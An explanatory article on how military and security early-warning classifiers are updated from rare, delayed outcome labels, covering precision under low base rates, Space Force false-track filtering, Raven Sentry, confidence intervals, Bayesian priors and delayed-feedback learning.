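# Updating AI early-warning classifiers from sparse outcome feedback, and the cost of response delay

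## What an early-warning classifier does and how it gets feedback

An early-warning classifier is a model that scores each observed event by how likely it is to be, or to precede, an attack. Armed forces use these models to detect missile launches in satellite and radar data, and security teams use them to detect intrusions in network traffic. Nearly all the events are harmless, so most alarms are false, and the people who maintain the model get very few examples of real attacks from which to correct it.

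Engineers train these models on records of past events, each labeled with what it turned out to be. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that turn an event's features into a score) until threats score higher than harmless events. This works for the weapons and habits in the records, but adversaries build new weapons and change their habits. The model therefore needs new cases after it enters service, and most of them have to come from its own daily operation.

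### The working cycle

The cycle starts with sensor data. In US missile warning, satellites watch for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and ground radars provide a second, independent observation. Software joins successive detections of the same object into a track. Sources other than missiles can also produce tracks, such as aurora, solar glare, interference, and jet afterburners.

The classifier then turns the features of the track, such as its speed and altitude, into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. According to a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, the rate of mistaken reports is adjustable, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated" (quoted in Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction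 534-16*). The instruction also sets different tolerances for different jobs. Missiles fired within a region arrive quickly, so commanders there accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, which feeds a president's decision, the instruction allows "little room for error". Newer rules may have replaced the document since, but they would not remove the trade-off.

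An alarm goes to people for review. When Iran fired some 300 missiles and drones at Israel on April 13, 2024, US Space Force crews heard three dings for each new track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, an operator checked the trajectory and the track's developing profile, and a second experienced operator confirmed the reading. The crew then notified an operations centre, whose staff identified the sites in the risk area and warned them. About half a dozen people worked on each track.

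In response, troops take shelter, interceptors launch, or a network team disconnects a machine. A missile then lands, or nothing does. The model can learn from this outcome only after someone records whether the event was a threat, which is called an outcome label. In the US system, this is partly a formal duty. The 2011 instruction makes the Missile Warning Center responsible for deciding whether a regional report was real or false, and a unit that has released a false report must cancel it immediately. If a missile event met the criteria and no operator reported it, that counts as a "mission failure".

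False alarms are easier to discover than misses because a false alarm leaves a report that someone can check. A miss goes unnoticed until another sensor picks up the event or the attack itself reveals it.

Last, the maintainers use the labels to update the system. They can move the threshold, or recalibrate by adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies without changing what the model has learned to look for. They can also retrain the model by fitting its parameters again with the new labels. The updated system's alarms largely determine which events people investigate, and so which labels are available for the next update. If the model wrongly stops raising alarms on some kind of event, the maintainers may also stop getting the labels that would reveal the mistake.

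### Why most alarms are wrong

A hypothetical classifier scores 10,000 events a year, 10 of which precede a real attack. It raises 200 alarms, and 8 of them are correct.

| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| No alarm | 2 | 9,798 | 9,800 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The 192 alarms on harmless events are false alarms, and the 2 threats without an alarm are misses. The base rate, the share of scored events that are real threats, is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, the share of real threats that set off an alarm, is 8 in 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, is 192 in 9,990, or about 1.9%. Precision, the share of alarms raised on real threats, is 8 in 200, or 4%.

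Someone who hears that the false-alarm rate is 2% may well conclude that an alarm is 98% likely to be right. The mistake is in the denominator. The false-alarm rate divides by all the harmless events, and there are nearly ten thousand of those; precision divides by the alarms. A small share of a huge group swamps a large share of a tiny one. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

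precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

and for the invented system this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0192) = 0.04.

The same calculation in odds shows that the classifier is doing quite well. Before any alarm, the odds that an event is a threat are 1 to 999. A threat is about 42 times as likely as a harmless event to set off an alarm (80% divided by 1.92%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 42 and raises them to 1 to 24. The odds are still low after an alarm because threats are so rare.

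Precision therefore depends on how common real threats are as well as on the model. In a war where 1,000 of the 10,000 events are real threats, a classifier with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise 800 correct alarms and about 173 false ones, for a precision of 82%. For half of peacetime alarms to be correct while the classifier still catches 8 threats, the engineers would have to cut the false alarms from 192 to 8, a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

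Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The invented system classifies 9,806 of 10,000 events correctly, or 98.1%, but a system that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% of them correctly.

Whether 4% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. A small team can investigate 200 alarms a year, or about four a week, which would alert it to 8 out of 10 attacks. But retaliating without investigating would be indefensible when 24 out of 25 alarms are false.

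### A real case: sorting false missile tracks

The US Space Force has a harder version of this problem. In 2022 its procurement arm held an internal competition, and the winning idea was a machine-learning filter for false missile tracks. In *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, Kane compared it to a spam filter. In *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reported that personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real events a month and a precision of roughly 0.08%, about one-fiftieth of the invented system's.

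The filter, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, assesses dozens of features of each track in real time, including motion, speed and altitude. Its developers used logs of past operations. Sodders reported that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim attributed the algorithms to the defence company Northrop Grumman and linked them to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation of missile-warning satellites.

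An 80% cut would save a lot of labour, reducing the monthly load from 6,500 tracks to about 1,300. There would still be around 240 false tracks for each real one, a precision of about 0.4%, so operators would still mostly be dismissing things that are not missiles. The claim that no real event was lost needs more care. The number of real events in the study matters far more than the total of 100,000 tracks for judging how often the filter might discard a missile, and Sodders did not give that number. If the study's tracks had the same mix as daily operations, only about 83 of them would be real events.

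More sensitive sensors can lower a classifier's precision. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024. They detect fainter heat sources, and many more of these are harmless than are missiles. The number of launches stays the same while the number of tracks grows, so the base rate of launches among tracks falls, and precision falls with it unless the sorting improves enough to compensate.

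Stengel said the operator makes the final decision. The software would mark a track as probably not a missile but still show it to a person. He had never heard of anyone replacing the human in this work. Sodders describes the software a little differently, as reducing the number of false events that reach operators at all. This difference affects feedback because a person who sees every doubtful track may notice a wrongly rejected missile, which can then become a training label. That chance mostly disappears if the software drops the track. Stengel also said that developers have to add new and modified weapons to the training scenarios as countries introduce them. For a weapon with few or no recorded launches, developers presumably have to rely on simulation or intelligence estimates instead of outcomes.

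Northrop aimed to deliver the tool in early 2025, and the Space Force planned to accept it for operations by March of that year. Neither appears to have announced its delivery or acceptance. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) cites it only as software that Northrop was developing in 2024. The tool may be in service without publicity, or other software may have replaced it.

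The second possibility is plausible because the system around the tool has changed. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted new ground processing for missile warning, known as FORGE, which Space Operations Command said would also support the existing SBIRS satellites. Its contractor, SciTec (2025), described machine learning throughout the software, a dramatic increase in sensitivity, and the ability to deliver improvements continuously into the working system. The announcement by Space Systems Command, the procurement arm that had funded the false-track filter, does not mention the filter. The satellites are changing too. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported in October that the last two of the older generation had retired. For a classifier, new sensors and processing are a form of drift, a change over time in the events observed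 or in what distinguishes threats from harmless events. Even if no adversary has changed anything, tracks from the old equipment may not be a good guide to tracks from the new equipment.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into a running picture of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the unit said existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". It wanted "confidence-scored alerts" that could be used whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a human supervises and can step in, or the process is fully automated. It also asked for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

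A confidence score's usefulness depends on its calibration. If alerts marked 90% turn out right 4% of the time, the score is worse than having none, particularly in the automated arrangement, where no one is there to discount it. Checking calibration requires outcome data, which a five-second limit on processing does not provide.

### Two delays

Label delay is the time between the classifier's score and the arrival of the outcome label. Response delay is the time between detecting an event and the arrival of whatever the defenders send to deal with it. Both delays begin at about the same moment, but they cause different kinds of harm.

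Suppose the invented system raises an alarm. A patrol reaches the place 40 minutes later, and intelligence staff need eleven weeks to establish whether anyone was preparing an attack. The 40 minutes are the response delay, which gives the adversary time to move, hide or strike. The resulting loss is limited to this one event. The eleven weeks are the label delay, during which the system scores about 2,100 more events and raises about 42 more alarms without learning from this case. Shortening one delay would not by itself shorten the other.

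Having people review an alarm before anyone responds adds to the response delay, but it can also produce a better-supported record of what the event was. An organisation that cuts the review to save minutes may get worse labels later.

### Launches in progress and attacks still to come

How long each delay lasts depends heavily on what the classifier is for. Warning of a missile launch in progress works on a scale of minutes to tens of minutes. The launch is a physical event that several sensors can observe, so whether there was a missile is usually known within the hour. That is only part of the label, however. As Agahi points out, detecting a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context. A missile test, for example, is a real launch, but a warning of attack based on it would be a false alarm.

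Forecasting an attack hours or days ahead is harder, because the attack depends on people who may still change their minds. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) named two main obstacles. Data on rare events are scarce and inconsistent, and individual decisions, which are sometimes impulsive or opportunistic, are difficult to model. They found that no AI system at the time could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though they expected the technology to change quickly. They counted Raven Sentry, a US military model that forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, among the promising cases. A forecaster also has to wait for its labels, and when no attack comes, the label may be unclear, because the warning may have been wrong or the attackers may have called the attack off. The invented system is a forecaster, since its real threats precede attacks,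 and it has only ten of them a year to learn from.

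## How much a few outcomes can tell

Ten attacks a year are too few to give a good estimate of what share of attacks a classifier catches. The invented system detected 8 of 10. A worse system, with a true detection rate of 60%, would catch at least 8 of 10 about one year in six. A system with a true rate of 80% would catch six or fewer about one year in eight. Differences between one year's detections and the next year's are therefore mostly due to chance.

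### Confidence intervals for rare outcomes

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the same procedure were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For 8 detections in 10 attacks, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so the system may miss anywhere from about half of all attacks to about one in seventeen. For 192 false alarms in 9,990 harmless events, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.7% to 2.2%.

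The choice of formula matters with so few cases. The textbook version takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. For 8 out of 10 this gives 55% to 105%, and for 10 out of 10 it gives an interval of zero width, as if ten successes proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for *s* successes in *n* cases is

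(*s* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* × √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

Since *z*² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the success rate after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. For the invented system, the centre is 72% and the margin is 23 percentage points, which gives the 49% to 94% above. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no results. Both papers are about evaluating language models, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks.

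A more common mistake is to use the wrong *n*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain what the classifier is meant to detect. The sample size for the detection rate is 300, not 2,000, and for a year of the invented system's events it is 10.

Ten attacks may provide less evidence than ten independent cases. Anglin shows that intervals are too narrow when cases cluster, as when one person writes several of the texts. Attacks also cluster. If three groups carried out the ten attacks and each group stuck to one method, the classifier would probably catch or miss most of a group's attacks together. The amount of evidence would then be closer to that from three independent cases than from ten.

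The interval narrows slowly as more years of data come in. If the system kept catching 80% of attacks for ten years, the interval would narrow to 71–87%, provided that neither the system nor the attackers changed. It would take about 84,000 attacks, or more than 8,000 years, to estimate the detection rate as precisely as one year of data estimates the false-alarm rate.

### Where the information lies

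Collecting more ordinary data does not solve the problem, because nearly all of it is harmless events. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classes events that make up 1% or less of the data as extremely rare. The invented system's threats, at 0.1%, are well below that threshold.

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) analyzes how precisely a simple classifier can be estimated from such data. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an event by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Ordinarily, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the whole dataset. Wang proved that when events are rare, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*₁, where *n*₁ is the number of rare events alone. The invented system has 10,000 events a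 year, but the precision of its weights would depend mainly on the 10 that are threats.

Engineers can therefore discard most of the harmless events. If they kept all 10 threats and a random 1,000 of the 9,990 harmless events, they would lose very little precision. In the simplest case, where the features have no real effect, Wang's formulas imply that the variance of the estimates rises by about 1%. Keeping only 10 harmless events would double the variance. Engineers must correct for the sampling, or the model's estimated probabilities of a threat will be far too high. Wang also found that copying the rare events until the two classes balance, another common practice, takes more computation and can make the estimates less precise.

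These theorems describe what happens as the number of rare events grows large. The invented system has only ten, so it probably does worse than they suggest. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) studies tests of whether a feature is related to the outcome and finds that their power seems to depend on the number of rare events, not the overall sample size. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026) notes that choosing which features to use is difficult for the same reason. An analyst's hour is therefore usually better spent checking whether a suspicious event was a real attack than confirming that another ordinary event was harmless. Harmless events that closely resemble threats are a partial exception, and some sampling methods deliberately favour them.

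### Why feedback favours fewer alarms

In a year, the maintainers of the invented system can receive 192 labels that mark an alarm as false, or about one every other day, but at most 2 that reveal a miss.

The maintainers would therefore notice a rise in false alarms much sooner than a fall in the detection rate. If false alarms rose by half, from 16 a month to 24, three months would be enough to show it. The maintainers would count about 72 false alarms instead of the expected 48, and at the old rate chance would rarely produce more than 62. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, they would need to see roughly 35 to 40 attacks to have a good chance of noticing, which would take nearly four years.

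Suppose the maintainers raise the threshold, which halves the false alarms to 96 a year and lowers the detection rate from 80% to 70%. The drop in false alarms is obvious within two months. The extra misses average only one a year, and there is a 38% chance that the classifier will detect at least 8 of the next ten attacks, the number expected at the old rate. The maintainers could reasonably conclude that the change had done no harm and raise the threshold again. A single terrible miss could lead them to lower it, but until one occurs, nearly all the evidence they see favours fewer alarms.

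US tornado warnings offer a partial parallel. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they formed rose from about a quarter to 70% in 2011, then dropped to 63% in 2012 and about 50% from 2013 to 2016. False alarms also fell. Forecasters' ability to tell tornadoes from other storms had stayed about the same, so Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning. The timing fits the calls for fewer false alarms after the spring 2011 tornadoes, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri.

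About three-quarters of warnings were false at the time, and Brooks and Correia calculated that cutting that share by one percentage point from that level would lower the detection rate by about two. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had faced no such pressure, barely changed in 2012. This comparison supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the usual length of a tornado warning also fell from 45 to 30 minutes, which lowered some of the same measures.

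The Commerce Department's inspector general later commissioned a review. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, reported that the service had met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years since fiscal 2011 but missed its detection goal in all 12. They could not determine the cause, but thought the pattern was consistent with a higher threshold.

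The pressure here came from public criticism, not from labels fed into a model. The weather service also records about 1,400 tornadoes a year, so a fall from 70% to 50% shows up quickly. With ten attacks a year, detecting the same fall would take about four years.

### Events that have never happened

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. For ten trials, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

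If the invented system had caught all ten attacks, it could still miss a quarter of attacks in the long run. The same limit applies to the Space Force's filter for false missile tracks, which discarded no real events in its proof-of-concept study. If that study contained about 83 real events, the filter could still discard up to 3.6% of real events in the long run, or roughly two missiles a year at about five real events a month.

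A large nuclear attack has never happened, so the record can give only an upper limit on how often one might occur. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counted from 1955, to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with any yearly probability of nuclear war up to about 4.5%, including one in a million. Five more years without a nuclear war would lower the upper limit only to 4.2%.

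A long peace is weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes simulations in which the risk of a large war never changes. Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long as the one after the Second World War.

The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, which is clearly wrong for nuclear war. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of the risk of the whole 66 years.

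Years without an attack put an upper limit on the base rate but provide no evidence about a warning classifier's detection rate. There has been no large nuclear attack on which to test detection, so the rate could be anything from 0% to 100% as far as we know from experience. False alarms, meanwhile, keep accumulating. Suppose a warning centre has one serious false alarm a year and would certainly detect a real attack. If the yearly probability of attack is at most 4.5%, the centre's precision is at most about 4%, and the record gives no lower limit.

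Hellman proposes studying partial failures to learn more from the record. The Concorde airliner had no fatal crash until July 2000, when one crash changed it from statistically the safest airliner to the most dangerous. Before then, its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. These were the first two steps of the accident in 2000. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step separately, using data from other aircraft for the steps that have not yet occurred. Hellman applies a simple version of this approach to nuclear crises and estimates the risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year.

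It is hard to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable figure for the chance that it would have been used, if the reports are correct. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing. The paper collects 60 historical incidents but declines to calculate a probability because that would take considerable guesswork. That seems right for the overall probability. Partial failures are still useful for finding weak points, and a classifier's maintainers have a kind that is easier to work with, namely attacks that the classifier detected but scored barely above the threshold.

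### Combining a few outcomes with what was known before

Maintainers usually know something about a classifier before it enters service, from trials or from a similar system. Bayesian updating combines that knowledge, called the prior, with new outcomes. For a detection rate, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each rate between 0% and 100% is. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* detections and *m* misses,

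Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *m*).

This is the Beta-binomial update. The parameters work like counts of earlier cases, so Beta(8,2) is equivalent to 10 past attacks with 8 detected, and Beta(80,20) to 100 with 80 detected. Both give an estimated detection rate of 80%, but new evidence shifts the estimate much more under Beta(8,2).

| Prior | Estimate before | After one miss | After one detection | After a year with 5 of 10 detected |
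|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8,2) | 80% | 73% | 82% | 65% |
| Beta(80,20) | 80% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

Which response is better depends on the true detection rate. If it is still 80%, the drop to 73% is an overreaction to one unlucky case. If attackers have found a method that halves their chance of detection to 40%, the stronger prior is dangerously slow, because the estimate would take about 60 attacks, or six years, to fall to 65%. With Beta(8,2), it would take about six attacks.

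When they have no earlier knowledge, Bowyer and colleagues start from Beta(1,1), in which all rates are equally plausible. Adding the invented system's 8 detections and 2 misses gives Beta(9,3), with an average of 75% and a 95% range of 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) considers a Beta prior for the share of wars above a given size and cites the ease of including existing beliefs as an advantage. In a warning system, this ease is also a risk, because anyone can set the prior's parameters to 80 and 20, and that choice will outweigh years of real outcomes.

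Anyone who proposes a strong prior such as Beta(80,20) should therefore have evidence equivalent to 100 comparable attacks. Simulated attacks count for less than real ones because their designers can include only methods they have thought of, so a team might reasonably count 100 simulated attacks as 10 real ones. Attacks from before a change in the sensors or the adversary should also count for less. The same cases must not count twice, so if Beta(8,2) comes from last year's record, only this year's attacks should update it.

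It also matters who chooses the prior. A manufacturer has an interest in one that gives a high estimate of the detection rate and changes little with new outcomes. So do operators who are tired of false alarms, since a high detection rate makes a higher threshold look acceptable. It is better for the prior to be chosen by someone who is accountable for missed attacks and has no stake in sales or workload. That person should record the choice in writing before the outcomes arrive, and also publish the result under a more sceptical prior. If the two priors lead to different decisions, the outcomes have not settled the question, and the decision depends on judgement.

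The prior should describe how often the system detects attacks, not how bad a miss would be. A commander who fears a miss should account for that when choosing the threshold. If that fear makes the prior more pessimistic, nobody can check the resulting estimate against outcomes.

### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry, the US military model that forecast Taliban attacks, is a practical example of these problems. The main account is *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024). Thomas Spahr took part in the project and was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at NATO's Kabul headquarters from July 2019 to July 2020, so it is an insider's view, though fairly candid.

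As coalition troops left Afghanistan, the headquarters lost informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts. Its intelligence staff wanted a model to warn of attacks on district and provincial centres at least 48 hours ahead. They used only unclassified data so that engineers without security clearances could work on the model and Afghan partners could see the results.

The team trained the model on three unclassified databases of past attacks. When the press reported an attack, analysts went back over the preceding weeks and gathered commercial satellite images and social media posts from places such as mosques, known meeting points and infiltration routes. This was a practical way to get labels, but it biased the training data towards attacks large enough to make the news.

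The model monitored 17 commercial geospatial sources, along with open-source reporting and mapping data. It looked for anomalies, such as movement along an old infiltration route or residents behaving as if they expected an attack. It also accounted for background conditions, since attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30% illuminated and it was not raining. The risk usually crossed the warning threshold only after several anomalies. The team set the model up like a cancer screening test, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

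The model kept learning from real events, and analysts marked the inputs that mattered most. Spahr compares this marking to "liking" a song so that a music service plays more like it. Analysts and engineers also kept tuning the algorithm and cleaning the data. Each week, the analysts compared the model's output with other intelligence, then reported periods of higher risk for particular centres.

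In October 2020 the analysts judged that the model had reached about 70% accuracy, and it began operating full-time. In testing, it had shown what Spahr calls "sensitivity and alignment" to more than 41 insurgent attacks in five historically violent provinces, usually more than 48 hours ahead. The project ended with the war in August 2021, after about ten months of full operation. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* reports that Spahr later told The Economist the model was about as accurate as human analysts, "just at a much higher rate of speed".

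These figures are reasonable evidence that public data contained usable signs of dozens of real attacks, often two days ahead. But Spahr gives no count of false alarms, so we can't tell how good the warnings were. With 41 correct warnings out of 60, precision would be 68% and the system would be excellent, but with 41 out of 1,025, precision would be 4%, the same as the invented system's.

The 70% is also hard to interpret, because Spahr does not define accuracy. It could be the share of warnings that were followed by an attack, the share of attacks that the model warned of, or the share of all forecasts that were right, including forecasts of no attack. If it is the share of all forecasts, a model that never gave a warning would score above 70% wherever fewer than 30% of the forecast periods contained an attack. If it is the share of attacks, and the model warned of 29 out of 41, the 95%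 interval would be 56% to 82%. But "more than 41" may count only the attacks that the model detected, and Spahr does not give the total number of attacks in those provinces.

The longer the period a warning covers, the more likely it is to come true by chance. In one of Spahr's examples, the model warned of an attack on the provincial centre of Jalalabad between July 1 and July 12. In a place that suffers an attack every ten days on average, a 12-day warning issued at random would come true about 70% of the time. Spahr does not report how often the centres were attacked, so readers can't tell how much of the model's accuracy was skill. A comparison with a simple rule, such as a warning for every dark, dry, mild night in a violent province, would have helped.

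Constant tuning meant that the version analysts rated in October 2020 was not the one running in August 2021. Spahr told The Economist that the system was "getting better and better by the time it shut down". That may be true, but showing it would require separate counts of warnings, attacks and misses for the earlier and later periods, and he published none.

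## Labels that arrive late or only after an alarm

The maintainers of the invented system can learn from its ten attacks a year only after someone has recorded them as attacks. Some will still be unlabeled when the maintainers update the classifier, and others will never be labeled because no alarm prompted anyone to investigate.

### Why a missing label does not mean a harmless event

If the maintainers retrain the classifier at the end of each year, and staff take eleven weeks on average to confirm a real threat, about two of the year's ten threats will still have no label. Nobody reports that an ordinary event was harmless, so in the records those two look the same as the thousands of harmless events. If the maintainers count every unconfirmed event as harmless, they train the model to give low scores to two real threats. These are also the most recent threats, so they are the most likely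 to involve a new method of attack.

The simplest remedy is to wait, and how long depends on the spread of the delays. A common assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a pending label has the same chance of arriving each week, however long the case has been open. If the average delay is eleven weeks, 95% of labels arrive within 33 weeks. Maintainers who left out all events newer than that would train on data at least seven months old.

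Advertisers met this problem on a much larger scale. They want to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, and according to *Display advertising* (2017) the purchase can follow within milliseconds or take months. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) added a second model, for the delay, alongside the one for the purchase. In the terms of a warning system, an event without a label is either harmless or a threat whose label has not arrived yet. If *p* is the probability that the event is a threat, and *F*(*t*) is the share of threats that get a label within time *t*, then

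probability of a threat after time *t* without a label = *p* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(*t*)).

If an alarm has a 4% chance of being right and only confirmed threats ever get labels, then with the exponential delays above, that probability falls to 3.7% after one week without a label, 1.5% after eleven weeks, and 0.2% after 33 weeks. Training can use these probabilities in place of a flat "harmless" label, which lets it include recent events without treating their outcomes as settled.

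The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed delays. Yasui and Kato (2022), in *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, observed that explicit delay models are hard to specify and have performed poorly in practice, so their method doesn't assume a delay distribution. It uses older events, whose labels are final, to find positive cases that still looked negative at an earlier cutoff. These cases show which kinds of recent events are probably mislabeled, and training adjusts for those likely errors. The method requires a deadline after which every label is final, and it assumes that delays follow the same pattern now as before.

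An advertiser may have thousands of late purchases to estimate this adjustment from, while the invented system has about two late confirmations a year. Either method would also give wrong results if a new kind of attack took longer to confirm than the old kinds, which seems quite likely.

### How much delay slows learning

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay affects the regret of a learner that updates continually. Regret is the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Delay adds to the regret when outcomes come from a stable random process, and the amount added depends on the largest number of labels outstanding at once. It multiplies the regret when outcomes can follow any pattern, including one that an adversary picks.

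Their method for the adversarial case runs many copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes one prediction, then waits for its label. If every copy is waiting when a new event comes in, the method creates another. Each copy therefore gets its label before its next prediction, but it learns from only a small part of the data. If every event got a label after eleven weeks, the invented system would have about 2,100 labels outstanding at any time, so it would need about 2,100 copies, each handling roughly five events a year. Where regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of events, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes about 46 times as large (the square root of 2,100). A limit of 100 mistakes in 10,000 events would become 4,600, which is too high to be useful.

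That worst case arises when conditions hold steady for one delay period and then change, so each batch of labels describes a situation that has just ended. Few attackers change their methods that regularly. But an attacker who changes methods every few months is closer to this case than to the stable one, and shortening the label delay may help more against such an attacker than improving the learning algorithm.

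### Labels that miss the deadline

At some point the maintainers have to stop waiting for labels and train on what they have. Any label that has not arrived by then is censored. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) asks how many events a learner needs when labels are censored this way. Each event has features, a true label and a delay. The learner sees the label only if the delay is no longer than a window *W*, and *q*(*W*) is the share of events whose labels it sees.

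Gaikwad proved that there are cases in which any learner needs at least

*n* = *c* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / (*η* × *ε*²)

events to come within *ε* of the best achievable error rate with probability 1 − *δ*. Here *c* is a constant, and *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is: the size of the largest set of events that the family can sort in every possible way. The new quantity is *η*, the share of the information about the labels that gets through to the learner. Halving *η* doubles the number of events needed.

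The absence of a label can provide some of that information. If the delay does not depend on whether the event was a threat, the absence is uninformative and *η* equals *q*(*W*). If every real attack becomes obvious within a day, a day with no sign of an attack shows that the event was not a threat, so *η* is 1 even though most events never get a formal label.

Silence can also suggest that an alarm is real. Suppose analysts close 90% of the invented system's false alarms within a week but always need longer than that to confirm a real threat. After a week, 173 of the year's 200 alarms have labels, all of them "false". Of the 27 still open, 8 are real, so an open case now has a 30% chance of being a threat instead of 4%. Counting the open cases as harmless would mislabel every threat the system caught, and discarding them would leave no threats in the training set. Gaikwad's measure gives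 this silence a negative value because a 30% chance leaves more uncertainty than a 4% chance, even though the silence narrows the search for the 8 threats from 200 alarms to 27.

The simulations support modelling the absence of a label. With half of the labels arriving in time, a learner needed 3,200 examples to get within one percentage point of the best error rate when a label's absence was uninformative, and 1,600 when it was highly informative. In a separate test, learners that modelled the delay closed the gap to the best error rate, while those that discarded the unlabeled cases or counted them as negative were still about 2.5 points short after 6,400 examples.

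Gaikwad also found that waiting a moderate time for labels can work better than using immediate ones if early labels are often wrong. In one simulation, the excess error fell from 6.8 points with immediate labels to almost zero after a moderate wait, then rose again as longer waits left too few labeled cases. An analyst's first impression of an alarm is probably also less reliable than the finding of a completed investigation.

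An organisation can also pay to get some labels early, for instance by moving cases to the front of the investigators' queue. If it picks *B* cases at random, the effective sample size becomes

*n* × *q*(*W*) + *B*.

Suppose a quarter of the labels for 200 alarms arrive in time, and investigators speed up the labels for 30 of those alarms. The formula gives 50 + 30 = 80 timely labels. The expected number is about 72, since a quarter of the 30 would have arrived in time anyway, but the theorem holds only up to a constant factor, so this difference doesn't affect it. At 4% precision, about three of the 80 labeled alarms would be real threats.

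Gaikwad's best policy for choosing cases ranked each case by how much the plausible models disagreed about it, multiplied by the chance that its label would otherwise miss the deadline. This policy beat random selection at every budget tested. However, the cases it picks are unrepresentative, so the sample-size formula doesn't apply unless the learner reweights them. Gaikwad left the proof of an error bound open.

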